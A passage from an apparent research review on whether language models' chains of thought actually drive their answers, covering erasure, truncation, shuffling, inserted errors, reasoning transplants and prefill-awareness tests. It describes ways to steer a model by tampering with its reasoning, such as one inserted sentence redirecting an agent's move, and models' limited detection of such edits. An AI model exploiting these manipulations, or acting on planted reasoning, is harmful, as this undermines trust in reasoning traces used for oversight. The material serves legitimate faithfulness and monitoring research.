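| Addition modulo 60 | 1 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| A₄ × Z₅ | 1 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Counting marked items | 1 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.97 / 0.17 |

Qwen3-32B depended on its chain of thought as much for the two groups with shortcuts as for A₅. The researchers had expected filler to hardly reduce accuracy on those two groups and on counting, but they report that they were wrong. The model seems to have worked through all three group problems one step at a time, even when a shortcut was available.

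A general limit of transformers can't explain the drop in accuracy at n = 4 either, since the small two-layer models handled about 8 elements in one pass. Qwen3-32B had a harder task, because it had to find each result in a long table rather than process one token per element, but it also had far more layers. The experiment can show little at n = 16, because the model was close to guessing even with its chain.

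A large gap is evidence that this model needed its chain of thought to answer these questions. To conclude that any model would need one, we must also know that the best possible accuracy without a chain is low. Complexity theory provides that limit for A₅, which makes A₅ useful here and also a candidate for testing encoded reasoning.

### Erasing the chain on mathematics problems

He and colleagues next tested four reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The models were Qwen3-32B and three smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen3-32B on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24 and AIME25). Each model wrote its chain of thought as usual. The researchers then replaced the chain and forced an answer, blocking the model from reopening its reasoning section.

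Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the model. The remaining accuracy was 0.13 to 0.33, highest for the largest model. For Qwen3-32B, filler lowered accuracy by 0.82 on AIME24 and 0.69 on AIME25. With an empty chain, Qwen3-32B solved essentially none of the AIME problems.

Larger models solved more MATH-500 problems without a chain of thought, but the share they solved only with one stayed about the same. By contrast, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that the largest models' answers depended less on the chain. The choice of tasks may explain this, since none of the models tested on MATH-500 came close to solving most of its problems directly.

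The type of replacement also affects the result. The four erasing methods gave results within 0.11 of each other for the main models. For one Qwen3-8B checkpoint that He and colleagues had trained further, accuracy was 0.782 with the full chain, 0.274 with an empty one and 0.157 with random tokens, so the loss was 0.51 or 0.63 depending on the replacement. The random tokens may have distracted the model as well as removing its reasoning. Since the ceiling applies to every erasing method, the highest accuracy after erasing is the best estimate of what the model can do in one pass.

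Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, investigated which features of the reasoning text make answers more accurate. They tested five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions). Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the researchers could force the models to answer with one letter. Without any reasoning, the models scored 30.8% to 50.4%.

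| Text in the reasoning section | Change from no reasoning (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own chain | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens of the same length | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A chain for a different question, cut to the same length | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

The length and general style of the reasoning don't explain the gain in accuracy. A chain written for a different question has the same style, but it often made the model less accurate than no chain at all. A researcher who replaced the model's own chain with one of these would overestimate how much its accuracy depends on that chain, because the misleading text would cause some of the loss.

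### Cutting the chain short

When researchers keep the beginning of a chain, the replacement depends on what the model wrote, so the necessity theorem no longer applies. He and colleagues prove a different result for this case, which they call locality. Because the final answer still takes only about one pass, if the model answers correctly from part of its chain, a shallow circuit can work out the answer from the question and that part. Any sequential work the question needed was therefore done before the cut.

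One study measured how accuracy recovered as more of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME24 was kept, and how often the kept part already contained the correct answer.

| Share of chain kept | Accuracy | Share of kept parts that state the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The two columns rise together. AIME24 has 30 problems and the model wrote four chains for each, so the differences are 3, 6 and 10 chains out of 120. The simplest explanation is that the model copies the answer if it is already in the kept text and usually fails if it isn't. Accuracy rises with the length of the kept text because more of the chains have reached their answer within it.

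If a model gets a third of the questions right when given half of its chain, it had probably already solved most of those problems before the cut, and the rest of the chain was checking or repetition. On most of the other questions, it had not yet reached the answer and couldn't finish the work in one pass. The accuracy curve therefore partly measures how early the model reaches its answer, and doesn't necessarily show how much of the reasoning it used.

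The evidence for copying is strong but indirect. He and colleagues compared totals and didn't save the text of the chains, so they can't confirm that the problems the model got right were the ones whose answers it had already written. Their search for the answer also counted any exact match, so a number such as 12 could count when it appeared in an intermediate calculation, even if the model hadn't identified it as the answer. This may be why accuracy was always a little lower than the share of matches.

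He and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a drop in accuracy. If accuracy stays high after a cut, the answer was available by that point, but a drop shows only that this particular model couldn't finish in one pass. Another model might have managed it, or the same model with a few more tokens.

### Scrambling the chain

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 across all four models and every benchmark. The sentence that states the answer survives intact, so the model only has to find it. This result doesn't show that the order of the reasoning is unimportant, because the model had already written the chain in its original order, with each step building on earlier ones, before the sentences were shuffled.

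Shuffling individual tokens reduced Qwen3-32B's scores to 0.000 on AIME and 0.333 on MATH-500, the same as with an empty chain. The correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains, but nothing around it marked it as the answer. Ballon and colleagues, however, found that shuffled tokens kept a small part of the benefit of the original reasoning. Their multiple-choice format may have helped, since a model can pick the option whose words appear most often.

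He and colleagues argue that recovering the answer from shuffled tokens would mean putting them back in order, which takes sequential work that one pass can't do. That may be right, but their theorem doesn't establish it for these models, and another of their results shows that accuracy could fall simply because the shuffled chain no longer has the expected form. They built two models by hand for the A₅ problem that write identical chains, listing the running results and then repeating the final answer many times. One model answers with the most common token, and its accuracy was 1.000 after a shuffle. The other gives a fixed reply if the chain doesn't have the expected form, and its accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.018.

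The shuffled text contained the same information in both cases, so the second model failed because of how it processed the chain. Qwen3-32B might fail on scrambled text for a similar reason, since it was never trained on reasoning like that.

The pattern held in 19 of 22 Qwen3 checkpoints that He and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning, some of them with random rewards. One of the 19 lost 0.09 in accuracy when they shuffled its sentences, more than any of the original models. They excluded the other three checkpoints from their comparison because the answers did not depend on the chain, and accuracy was identical in every condition. One of these scored 0.325 regardless of the text in its reasoning section, close to what similar models score without a chain. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how models use their chains, but these three checkpoints are the clearest cases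 in which the load-bearing gap was zero.

### Can part of a chain be worse than none?

In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rises from its lowest point as more of the chain is restored. By contrast, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Chains* that some models score lower when their reasoning is cut short than when they answer directly. They measured how many tokens each model normally used, then limited it to a fraction of that. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when it reasoned and 53% when told to answer directly. With 30%, the scores were 7% and 47%. Grok 4.1 was far less sensitive to the limit and still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

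Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain misleads the model, for example by introducing quantities that it never works out. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the model running out of tokens before it answers, because they limited its output instead of inserting part of a chain and then asking for an answer. A model that reaches the limit mid-calculation may never give an answer, which the researchers would count as wrong. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy was 99.0% for chains that finished in time and 31.8% for those that didn't.

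The score for answering directly also looks too high. The test used AIME problems, and Qwen3-32B got almost none of these right when He and colleagues closed its reasoning section. Su and colleagues relied on instructions in the prompt to prevent reasoning and set each length limit relative to the usual length of that kind of response. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had been replying with only a number, cutting the reply to 30% of its usual length should have removed most of the answer. It still scored 47%, which suggests it was writing out some of its working.

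Inserting part of a chain and forcing an answer is a fairer test. When Ballon and colleagues did this in steps of 10%, accuracy generally rose with each step. However, 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions went from right with no reasoning to wrong with the full chain. Average accuracy doesn't show these losses because more questions went from wrong to right.

### Can half a chain be enough?

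Other studies have found that much of the chain is unnecessary. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning from four models on programming tasks, kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each chain, and had Qwen3-32B write the program with its own reasoning switched off. Keeping half the chain caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on any of their three benchmarks.

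Having a new model write the program could change the result even with the complete reasoning. As a control, they compared the program the new model wrote from each shortened chain with the one it wrote from the full chain, so any difference comes from the missing text.

However, the full chain added little accuracy in the first place, about 6 points on HumanEval Pro and 2 on MBPP Pro. Qwen3-32B scored 76.8% and 70.1% on these benchmarks with its own full chain, and 71.1% and 68.1% in a separate set of runs with reasoning switched off.

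| Part of Qwen3-32B's own chain | HumanEval Pro (%) | MBPP Pro (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.1 | 68.1 |
| First 25% | 72.0 | 67.9 |
| First 50% | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| First 75% | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| All | 76.8 | 70.1 |

On HumanEval Pro, the first half of the chain gave 3.1 of the 5.7 points that the full chain added, so by this measure the rest wasn't redundant. But the benchmark has only 164 tasks, too few to detect a loss of 2 or 3 points reliably. Across the four source models and both benchmarks, keeping only half the chain lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by about 1.4 points on average. None of these differences is convincing alone, but together they suggest a small real loss.

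The form of the answer also helps explain the contrast with AIME. A program can be a hundred tokens or more, so the model has many forward passes after the chain ends and can work out later lines from earlier ones as it writes. He and colleagues' limit applies only to short answers, so it doesn't restrict the model here.

Some of the chains probably contained a finished program well before the end. In one example from Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a 12-line function, and the complete function appeared 211 tokens before the chain ended. They also cut each chain shortly after the first code that looked like a solution. This removed 31% to 46% of the reasoning on the two benchmarks and changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +1.3 points. As with AIME, cutting the chain after the model has written its answer lowers accuracy much less than cutting it before.

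### What else shapes a truncation curve

Accuracy depends on where the reasoning is cut as well as how much is removed. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes cuts at points where the model was very uncertain about the next token, which often mark a change of direction. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%. A cut at a fixed percentage can fall in the middle of a calculation, where it is harder to answer. Its position also varies with the length of the chain, so the halfway point might come after 500 tokens in one chain and 8,000 in another.

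Cutting at a fixed number of tokens creates a different problem, because some chains will already have finished. If the chains that finish first are more often correct, accuracy among the rest falls even when further reasoning does no harm. Suppose a model has 100 unfinished chains and would get 70 right if it had to answer. Fifty then finish, 45 of them correctly, leaving 50 of which 25 would be right. Accuracy among unfinished chains has fallen from 70% to 50%, although no answer has changed. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) studied the drop in accuracy among unfinished chains after about 2,000 tokens, and found that this change in which chains remained accounted for falls of 16.8 and 24.4 points in its two main set-ups.

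Researchers also have to make sure that the model stops reasoning at the cut. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that when researchers ended a chain very early, some models kept reasoning in the answer section unless forced to answer. GPT-OSS-20B gave only its answer when told to, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often didn't. The second model would appear to need less of its chain when it had only moved the reasoning into the answer section.

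Even when the answer is forced correctly, the accuracy curve can be misleading. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply between 90% and 100% of the chain. In 27% of its chains, the model wrote a LaTeX command that puts a box around the answer, which made it more likely to choose option A when the researchers asked for a single letter. Comparing only the empty chain with the full one would have led them to underestimate how much the reasoning helped.

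## When the reasoning is altered, does the answer follow it?

Erasing a chain of thought shows how well a model can answer without it, but not what the model does with a chain that is wrong.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into single sentences of a model's reasoning and recorded how often the answer changed. Jia and Mu worked on a larger scale and also sorted the results by how the model handled the mistake.

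### One wrong step

The test starts from a question the model has already answered correctly in at least three written steps. The researchers alter one step, delete everything after it, and have the model continue from there to a new answer. They do this a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain. Jia and Mu argue that the test resembles real cases in which a wrong step comes from outside the model, such as a faulty tool output or notes from another model.

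Suppose the original step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8, and the altered step adds 7 to 5 and gets 12. In a silent bypass, the model writes that there are 8 apples without mentioning the change. In a self-correction, it points out that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, and then gets 8. In error propagation, it continues from 12 and gives a wrong answer.

The main model was Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. Jia and Mu collected 21,238 continuations from 7,691 correct solutions, using seven kinds of edit, two that alter arithmetic and five that alter an argument in words. The percentages below are the share of continuations that ended in error propagation.

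| Edit | What it does to the step | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic change | Changes a number | 8.6 | – | – |
| Operation swap | Changes an operator, such as + to − | 2.6 | – | – |
| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer with certainty | – | 31.0 | 43.8 |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the correct answer | – | 26.4 | 43.4 |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | – | 24.5 | 43.5 |
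| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | – | 20.5 | 41.3 |
| Premise contradiction | Denies a fact | – | 8.5 | 32.4 |

### Harder tasks, more errors carried through

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a similar model from Meta, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before editing (%) | Silent bypass (%) | Self-correction (%) | Error propagation (%) |
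| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
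| DeepSeek | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, error propagation rises as accuracy before editing falls. The paper's introduction loosely equates difficulty with base accuracy, which would reverse the relationship. The same pattern appears within MMLU, where every subject has four options per question and received the same five edits. Gemma answered 93% of high-school psychology questions correctly, and 7.5% of its altered chains led to error propagation. In college mathematics, it answered 36% correctly, and 52.2% of its altered chains led to error propagation.

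Accuracy depends on both the task and the model, so low accuracy can reflect a difficult task or a weak model. Llama is less accurate than Gemma on all three tasks and has higher error propagation on each. But accuracy doesn't fully explain error propagation. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K (55.3%) was close to Gemma's on BIG-Bench Hard (57.9%), yet error propagation was 12.4% for Llama and 40.9% for Gemma. Something else about the tasks or the edits must also matter.

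The DeepSeek model carried few errors through to its answer on any task. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning trained it to check its work. However, this model reasons in a separate section before it writes a solution, and the researchers altered steps in the solution. If the original, correct reasoning was still in the context, the model might have taken the right answer from it without checking anything. The DeepSeek results are therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to an error in the reasoning section itself.

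*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* does cover that case.

This 2026 paper reports that reasoning models often give the correct final answer even after an error is inserted into their chain of thought. To test whether a model recovered from the error or ignored the chain, the researchers hide the question while the model writes its final answer, so it has only the altered chain to work from.

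### Difficulty or the kind of error?

In the first version of their experiment, Jia and Mu used only arithmetic edits on GSM8K and only verbal edits on the other two benchmarks, so the low figure on GSM8K could have come from the type of edit rather than the task. To check, they rewrote the verbal edits to state wrong numbers and applied them to GSM8K. They also applied arithmetic edits to multistep arithmetic, one of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

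| Error propagation in Gemma | GSM8K (%) | Multistep arithmetic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic edits | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Verbal edits | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Error propagation is higher on the harder task with both kinds of edit. It rises from 3.9% to 64.5% with arithmetic edits and from 6.5% to 18.6% with verbal ones. Jia and Mu compare 6.5% with 64.5% in their introduction, but those figures differ in both the task and the kind of edit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

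The kind of edit also makes a 45.9-point difference on the harder task. The model can more easily ignore a false remark than a wrong number, which directly spoils the calculation. But on two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, errors propagated slightly less after arithmetic edits than after verbal ones.

Jia and Mu describe the rise from 3.9% to 64.5% as sixteenfold, which is probably too high. The 3.9% combines changed numbers with swapped operators, and swapped operators rarely had any effect. When the researchers only added 1 to a number, the rise was elevenfold, from 6.1% to 68.1%. Doubling the number gave almost the same result, so the size of the error hardly mattered.

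They also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. The four figures in the table are a better guide than these percentages, which are not shares of all the variation in outcomes. The hardest level in this analysis also contained only arithmetic edits, so the statistical model could not separate difficulty from the kind of edit there.

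### Which labels are reliable?

Error propagation is fairly easy to recognise because it requires a wrong final answer. Distinguishing a silent bypass from a self-correction takes more judgement. If the altered step contains a 7 and the model then calculates with 3 without comment, it may have corrected the 7 or never used it.

Jia and Mu had another language model, Claude Haiku, classify the unclear cases. They tried four versions of its instructions on the 15,336 continuations without error propagation. The share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, so the split between bypass and self-correction depends mostly on the wording of the instructions. The number of error propagations stayed the same only because Haiku was not asked to reconsider those cases.

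Better evidence comes from two people who independently labelled 500 continuations. They always agreed with each other on whether the error had propagated. Their combined verdict on that question matched the published label in 96.2% of cases, but the match fell to 76.0% when they chose among all three outcomes. Most of the mismatches were continuations whose published label was self-correction but which the two people labelled silent bypass.

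The exercise also revealed a scoring fault on BIG-Bench Hard. Of 35 continuations that an automatic rule had marked as error propagation, 14 had reached the correct answer. In most such cases, the program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the answer. In a small random sample, the two people found error propagation in 6 of 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 11 under the published labels. They found it in 4 of 27 from MMLU and in none of 8 from GSM8K. The published 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is therefore probably too high, and the sample is too small to confirm that errors propagate more there than on MMLU. The comparison between MMLU subjects doesn't have this problem.

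Jia and Mu also trained a small classifier on Gemma's internal states around the altered step, and it predicted error propagation with 86.2% accuracy. Across 11,556 runs, pushing those states along the direction a classifier had learned did not reliably change the outcome. The strongest push along a combination of eight directions changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

### Answers that were never secure

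Jia and Mu keep only questions the model first answered correctly, because an edit can't make an answer wrong if it was wrong already. The drawback is that correct answers are less secure on hard tasks.

Suppose a model knows the answer to 15% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets about 36% right, and nearly three in five of those are lucky guesses. If an edit only makes the model guess again, about 44% of its correct answers become wrong. Gemma scored 36% in college mathematics, where error propagation was 52.2%. Guessing again could account for most of that, even if the model ignored the edit's content. The same arithmetic gives about 2% for high-school psychology, where Jia and Mu found 7.5%. Part of the rise in error propagation across subjects would therefore appear even if the edits only made the model guess again.

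A model can abandon a correct answer even when its reasoning hasn't been edited. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* examined points where a model's reasoning had already reached the right answer, and generated new continuations from each. At the 12 points where the original chain went on to a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the right one, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

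Jia and Mu don't report results for a harmless edit, such as a rewording of the same step, which would show how many answers change because of the disturbance alone. They do check how many of the new words in the altered step reappear in the continuation. On MMLU, 3.8% reappeared in cases of error propagation and 1.9% in cases of silent bypass. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 1.7% and 0.8%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the overlap is so small that many answers could have gone wrong for other reasons.

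The result on multistep arithmetic is much harder to explain away. The answers are whole numbers, so few of the correct ones can have been lucky guesses. The verbal edits serve as a rough control, because they disturbed the same kind of question but caused error propagation only 18.6% of the time. When the edit changed a number, the rate rose to 64.5%, which is good evidence that Gemma was calculating from the contents of the chain.

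### Does it matter where the error is?

Across all of Gemma's tasks, error propagation fell from 33.5% for edits a quarter of the way through the chain to 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. A late edit leaves more correct work before it and fewer steps after it to go wrong. With one or two steps remaining, 19.7% of errors propagated, compared with 41.0% with nine or more. Jia and Mu warn that the effects of chain length, position and difficulty are hard to separate here, because hard tasks often had short chains.

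Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found the largest effects late in the chain. They also corrupt one step and delete the rest, but they then read off the model's confidence in the answer without letting it continue. Their measure uses the margin m, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative:

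influence = 100 × (m with the clean chain − m with the corrupted chain) ÷ |m with the clean chain|

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the influence is 75. Ye and colleagues first divide each margin by a model-specific constant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the ratio.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, bracket matching, and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. They report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and that later steps add little, but the results in their table are less regular. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K and between steps 9 and 11 of 12 on bracket matching. On PrOntoQA, it came at the last of 16 steps for two of the three models, so there were no later steps in those cases. They also acknowledge that a low score for a late step might only mean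 that the earlier steps were already enough.

The two studies' findings about position can both be correct because they read out the answer differently, as in Bogdan and colleagues' comparison. An early error can spread only if the model continues writing after it.

The choice of method also affects how much the chain seems to matter. Both studies tested Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K. When the model could continue reasoning after the error, it carried 3.9% of errors through to its answer. When it had to answer immediately, its margin for the correct answer fell by 61.5% on average. These figures measure different quantities, but the first suggests that the chain hardly matters and the second that it matters a great deal. A plausible explanation is that Gemma can redo a simple calculation only when it has room to write. The second test also removes the steps after the error, so part of the fall comes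 from missing text.

On PrOntoQA, Gemma's average influence was −52.5, meaning that the corrupted chain increased its margin for the correct answer. A change this large shows that the text affected the model, though in an unexpected direction, so it doesn't support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning was written after the fact and played no part in the answer. One possible cause is that changing "every" to "no" makes the answer "False" more likely whatever the logic requires, which would increase the margin whenever "False" was correct.

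### Reasoning from another situation

A transplant replaces a whole stretch of reasoning with text written for a different case. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each turn it received the grid as text, reasoned, and chose to go left, right, up or down.

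The researchers paired the prompt from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They then forced the model to choose immediately. They ran 396 of these mismatched pairs and 396 controls in which the prompt and the reasoning came from the same decision.

At all three cuts, the model gave an average probability of 0.598 to 0.673 to the move that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to, and 0.129 to 0.165 to the move that belonged to the prompt. With 90% of the reasoning in place, the model's first choice matched the reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs and 98.5% of controls. The prompt therefore had some influence, but usually less than the reasoning.

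The result for the shortest transplants is surprisingly strong, given that in ordinary runs the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning. The choice of pairs may have inflated the figure for transplants, because the model often favoured moving right before it had done any reasoning. In decisions that ended in a move to the right, that move started with an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for up or down. If many of the transplanted chains came from decisions to move right, some of the apparent effect was a preference the model already had.

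*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* reports an even larger effect in a 7-billion-parameter driving model. Replacing the model's reasoning with a fixed passage that recommended a right turn lowered its navigation F1 score from 72.14% to 11.84%. F1 combines the share of a model's choices that are correct with the share of the correct choices that it finds.

A version that the researchers trained without any written reasoning scored 73.49%, so the model didn't need its reasoning to do this well. It depended on its chain anyway, as did the small models that He and colleagues trained on addition.

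The same kind of replacement hardly affected a second task, in which the model had to plot a path towards a target. The average error grew only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. This difference suggests that in the first task the model may have been copying the turn named in the passage. It couldn't copy a path in the same way, because a passage that says to steer right doesn't supply coordinates.

### Following the steps or copying the conclusion

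Altering a model's chain of thought can change its answer in two ways. The model may work from the altered steps, or it may copy a conclusion stated in the text. The answer depends on the chain in both cases, but if the model only copies the conclusion, the steps before it don't affect the answer.

The driving study includes a test meant to rule out copying. The researchers let the model write its own description of the scene, then reversed the directions so that "turn left" became "turn right". The navigation score fell to 16.80%, and they concluded that the model was following the reasoning rather than matching words. But the edited text still states the wrong turn, which the model could have copied. In their example, the text describes a sign pointing left to the elevator, then gives that sign as the reason to turn right. A model that followed the evidence in the passage would have turned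 left. Copying explains the low score at least as well, particularly since the model was trained on examples that state a decision in the reasoning and then repeat it as the answer.

Okcu and colleagues' short transplants are more informative. In ordinary runs, the median first mention of a possible move came about 30% of the way through the model's reasoning. Most of the 10% transplants would therefore have contained no move to copy, while most of the 50% and 90% transplants would have contained one. The preference for right turns still makes the 10% result uncertain.

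In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the model's reasoning was often enough to change its choice. The sentence said, without giving a reason, that the model had looked at the grid again and that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to the named move when its probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

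Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, found a model copying a result that contradicted its own working. They took a correct solution to a long multiplication and changed one digit of the final product. They gave the question and the altered solution to DeepSeek-R1 as its "previous thought". The model worked through the multiplication again and reached the last addition with both numbers correct, but then wrote down the altered total, which is 1,000,000 too high.

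Cui and colleagues also tested five reasoning models on six word problems, with one digit altered in the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong digit in every case the researchers could score, while o3-mini never did. The samples are tiny, DeepSeek-R1 returned no final answer to some of the problems, and all these models are now old. The researchers also put the altered reasoning in the user's message, so the models may have treated it as information from the user rather than as their own work.

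Stated answers had a similar effect in Jia and Mu's experiment. On MMLU, asserting a wrong answer propagated the error 31.0% of the time, while denying a fact did so 8.5% of the time. When they asserted wrong answers in Llama's GSM8K solutions, Llama wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases because it treated the assertion as the final answer. They left those results out of their main comparison. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), citing earlier work, describes following a stated final answer as a known tendency that is strongest in small models. This is relevant to the two transplant studies, whose models have only 7 billion and about 20 billion parameters.

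Whether a model can copy an answer from the reasoning it is given depends partly on how its answer is elicited. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave one model's reasoning to another in instalments. When the second model was forced to answer AIME problems, it mostly extracted an answer already in the reasoning. When it could write freely, it also benefited from reasoning that had not yet reached an answer.

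Researchers have several ways to make copying less likely. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses GPT-5 to make small changes to each chain, such as adding a negation, so that it implies the opposite answer without stating it. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) transplants reasoning between runs of diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing left to right. Its control inserts the same tokens in random order. If the scrambled version changes the answer just as much, the effect comes from the vocabulary rather than the argument.

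*Thought Branches* (2025) transfers reasoning between two versions of the same question, so the reasoning still fits the prompt. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of each chain after the same question without the hint and generated 100 continuations. If the answers still lean towards the hinted option, the hint must have affected the earlier reasoning. Varying how many sentences they transfer can also show whether the lean appears before the chain states an answer.

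Changing an intermediate number and deleting everything after it is simpler and leaves no final answer for the model to copy. Gemma's 64.5% on multistep arithmetic is therefore the strongest evidence here that a model works from its written steps. However, Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as error propagation, without checking whether it is the number the altered step implied.

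## Does the model treat the inserted text as its own?

When a researcher alters a step, the model has to respond to text it might never have written, so its response may reveal little about how it uses the reasoning it normally writes. *Thought Branches* calls inserted text off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point in the chain, and on-policy if it could have.

The model has no record of who wrote each token, so it can judge whether a step is its own only from the text. Edits that are unlikely or don't fit can bias the test in either direction. The model may discount such a step, which makes the chain of thought seem to matter less than it does, or the step may disrupt the model's reasoning, which makes the chain seem to matter more.

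### Can models tell that someone has edited their text?

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models distinguish inserted text from their own, an ability they call prefill awareness. They used questions with little at stake, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, because a model that backs away from a harmful prefill may only be objecting to the content. They started with 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and kept a question for a given model only if the model made the same choice all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

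They then tampered with the model's side of the conversation in three ways:

- **Thinking:** a few sentences of reasoning that lean towards one option and stop mid-sentence.
- **Direct answer:** roughly the first 25 words of a reply that has already picked an option.
- **Past round:** a complete earlier reply that picks an option, after which the user asks for one final answer.

Wang and colleagues measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text, and requiring it to answer immediately. They measured resistance by checking whether the model's final choice differed from the one the inserted text supported.

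When the inserted thinking opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected tampering with a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and resisted the insertion 48.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model flags tampered text and how often it accepts untampered text, so guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged untampered text, so its score means it caught only about 35% of the tampering.

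Detection and resistance were only weakly correlated (0.08) across all models, kinds of tampering and directions of argument. When its thinking was tampered with, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted without flagging anything in 25% of cases and flagged the text but followed it in 11%.

Within that one condition, however, the same figures imply that the model resisted about 68% of the time when it flagged the text and 38% when it didn't. Resisting may sometimes have led the model to flag the text, because the question about tampering came last. In one case the model answered "freshwater" after thinking that supported saltwater, then cited the contradiction as evidence that someone had inserted the thinking.

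### What gives an edit away?

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the basic versions of the inserted text itself when told to argue for a given option. Wang and colleagues also had other models reword these versions without changing the argument. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 and had little effect on resistance. Text that argued against the model's preference had 32 times the odds of being resisted, but only 1.7 times the odds of being detected. So the model mostly flagged text because of its wording and resisted it because it disagreed with the argument.

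The 67.6% is a poor guide to edits in real reasoning, because Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't accept text in its reasoning section. The researchers had to put imitation reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that labeled it as thinking. When the model could explain its verdict, 97% of its explanations for tampered thinking mentioned an unusual structure, mainly this tag. These explanations don't prove what caused the verdicts, but the tag is an obvious clue that a normal chain of thought wouldn't contain.

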